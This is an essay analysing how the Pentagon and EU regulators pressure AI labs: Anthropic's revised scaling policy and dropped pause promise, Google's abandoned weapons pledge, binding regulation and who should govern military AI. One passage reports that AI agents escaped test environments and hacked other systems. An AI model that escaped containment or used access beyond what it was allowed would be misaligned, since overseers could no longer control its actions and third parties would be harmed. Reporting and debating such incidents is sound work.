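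Employees have been the most visible check at Google, but not a very effective one. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. A Google director resigned over the military contracts, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that two Google DeepMind researchers had also left by October, and that the BBC reported others had gone or were preparing to go. In 2018 protests persuaded Google to let a Pentagon contract lapse. Google now has more to lose by withdrawing, because its competitors are on the same networks.

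### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models' capabilities became more dangerous. Its central promise, as quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. In a later version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

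Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the company could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cases where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to ask the US government to regulate. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

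Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the general promise and now commits Anthropic to delaying its work in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone with a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained their own risks, it will wait until it matches them. A highly capable model is roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, so these commitments do not apply to weaker models.

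The policy requires no delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which falls between the two situations and is the case that worries safety researchers most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A promise to be careful if others are careful can sustain cooperation, much like the joint refusal described earlier, but only if each lab can see what the others are doing.

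Other parts of the policy survived. Anthropic still promises, whatever its competitors do, to keep the protections it introduced in May 2025 against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and against theft of its models. But it turned a stricter security standard, meant to stop theft by hostile states, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments."

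Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came around to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy gave it a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. They object that under the new policy Anthropic sets its own goals and largely grades itself. They also think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not be.

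Anthropic has since strengthened the oversight without restoring the promise. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though it is not obliged to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

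### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Anthropic released the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the two were unrelated, according to Gizmodo, and a source quoted in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco) called the change "separate and unrelated." These denials are weak evidence, because a company that had given in to a threat would probably say the same.

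Anthropic could not have rewritten a long policy, which needs the board's approval, in response to a meeting held that day. The employee who led the rewrite says he had been pushing for it for about a year. But the dispute with the Pentagon had been running since the fall and could have influenced the rewrite more gradually, for example by making Anthropic want to seem less hostile to an administration that disliked AI regulation. The dates are not enough to tell whether it did.

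The content of Anthropic's policy change is better evidence of its motive than the timing. The Pentagon wanted permission for two uses of Claude, and the pause promise that Anthropic dropped had no bearing on either. The disputed restrictions came from Anthropic's usage policy, one of the documents that, according to the new policy, cover matters outside catastrophic risk. Two days after the change, the company refused Hegseth's demand. A lab trying to placate him would have made a concession on the two disputed uses instead.

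Anthropic's own explanation mentions the government, but not as a source of threats. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the "anti-regulatory political climate" made government action unlikely, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead."

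On this account, Washington weakened the promise by leaving Anthropic's competitors unregulated. This was not compellence, because nobody made a demand. OpenAI's behavior fits the same explanation. In April 2025, long before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both labs allowed for the same exception, though only Anthropic later faced an ultimatum.

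### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." It removed the list on February 4, 2025. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

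The timing again looks suspicious. Trump had taken office two weeks earlier, and the Justice Department was asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, so the company had good reason to please the new administration. That same week, Google told its staff it was dropping its diversity hiring targets, citing Trump's executive orders and its status as a federal contractor. Google was evidently willing to cite the government as a reason for that retreat, so the fact that it didn't do so for the other retreat makes it slightly more believable that the government wasn't a reason there.

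The stronger evidence is that Google's competitors had moved first, while Biden was still president. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir. Google could see a market forming without it, and five months after dropping the pledge it won a Pentagon contract with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

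Competition and state pressure are hard to separate when the customer is the state. One test is whether refusing the state's request would leave a lab worse off than if the state had never asked. Google would have missed a sale by keeping its pledge, so by this test it responded mainly to an opportunity. Anthropic faced a threat, because it lost its existing contract when it kept its restrictions and received a designation that frightened other customers. The test can't detect threats that were made in private or that a company anticipated and avoided.

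If Kyodo's account is right, Google later obtained narrow limits on weapons and surveillance in a contract, 14 months after giving up its general promise about both. By then Anthropic's refusal had made those two limits widely known, and Google's employees were watching for them.

### Pressure toward more safety

Governments also push labs to be more careful. In June, the US government took Fable 5 offline until Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The European Union has a more regular process. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, about $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be roughly $2 billion, ten times the ceiling of its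 Pentagon agreement.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the rules would not apply to some of a lab's riskiest work.

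Both companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so the investigations could discourage reporting, as could another sudden recall in Washington. The Commission could avoid this by treating prompt disclosure as grounds for a smaller fine.

Labs themselves have asked for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

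The November proposal is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise to pause. A lab that pauses alone falls behind, which a law requiring every lab to pause would prevent. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument implied, and the November proposal answers much of that complaint.

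A lab also risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Mandatory testing does cost small companies more relative to their size. A law limited to the most capable models would avoid much of this problem, since few small companies can afford to train them.

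### When a law is harder to bargain away

A lab can quickly change a voluntary policy but not a law, and everyone negotiating with it knows this. Suppose a lab would lose 30 by accepting a government's demand and faces an expected loss of 60 from punishment if it refuses. It would accept. If accepting also meant breaking its own published policy, the embarrassment might add 10 to its loss, and it would still accept. If accepting instead meant breaking a law, with expected penalties of 40, it would lose 70 in total and so would refuse. An official who understands this may not make the demand.

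A law also applies to the lab's competitors, so a government cannot get around one lab's refusal by buying what it wants from another. The Pentagon did that when Anthropic refused.

But this protection depends on who enforces the law. If the official making the threat can also promise not to prosecute, the 40 drops out of the calculation. The Defense Production Act has long gone further and protected companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying an order under it. A law enforced by a different government is more useful to a lab, because the US government cannot waive a European fine. It can still put pressure on the EU, however. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

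Some laws also let the lab decide what its policy says. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a lab to break its promises secretly, but a lab can still withdraw them openly, as Anthropic did in February.

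The largest gap is in military use. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon. In the United States, the main rules on human control of autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, so the Pentagon, which was the customer in the dispute over "all lawful uses", could change part of what counted as lawful.

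### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's defenders think elected officials should decide this. Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic," according to *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026). Michael argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies obey them, and that no company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed."

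Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, has given the most developed version of this argument, which Wiblin (2026) discusses at length. He argues that even a seemingly innocent term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Putting the term in a supplier's contract gives the supplier a say in those judgments, although nobody elected its executives. The Pentagon had a practical version of the same complaint. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026), an official said that the two exceptions had large gray areas and that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was unworkable.

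Wiblin, a podcast host who has long supported regulating AI, answers that a democracy does not oblige people to work on projects they think are wrong. If a company refuses to sell something, the government can still buy it elsewhere or make it. Chatham House adds that technology sellers routinely restrict how their products are used, for example by country or industry. By contrast, thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* calls the "all lawful use" clause highly unusual.

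Wiblin also cites a YouGov/*Economist* poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll weakens the claim that the public was on the Pentagon's side, but it doesn't settle who should decide, since people can like a company's rules without wanting companies to make them.

Michael's argument also has a gap, because he treats whatever Congress has not forbidden as approved. Congress has passed no detailed rules on military AI, and that silence does not oblige a supplier to help. The argument would be stronger if Congress had debated mass analysis of purchased data and voted to allow it.

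The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found a more accommodating supplier, and Amodei offered to help it do so. They still disagree about whether the government may punish a company for refusing. Luckey's argument does not justify such punishment, because an elected government's right to choose its weapons does not entitle it to any company's labor on any terms.

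Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will let a private company control it, so Anthropic had to accept a subordinate position or expect the state to try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that predicting what powerful governments will do is not a reason to approve of it. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's conduct, since a government with that fear would regulate every lab instead of punishing one and signing up its competitors. Thompson's prediction still deserves serious attention from anyone running a lab, whether or not it justifies what happened.

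A lab's right to refuse is hardest to defend when the government can't buy from anyone else. If every frontier lab insisted on the same restrictions, their executives would in effect be setting military policy, and Luckey's objection would be a serious one. The government could then build its own model, or Congress could decide which uses to require, permit or forbid.

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should have done so already, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if it had. Uren agrees but expects fixed rules to become outdated quickly, so he wants Congress to concentrate on transparency and oversight, with a few firm limits. Legislation might not have prevented this dispute, however. If Congress had voted to allow mass domestic surveillance, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to give up its principle or risk losing the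 military as a customer.
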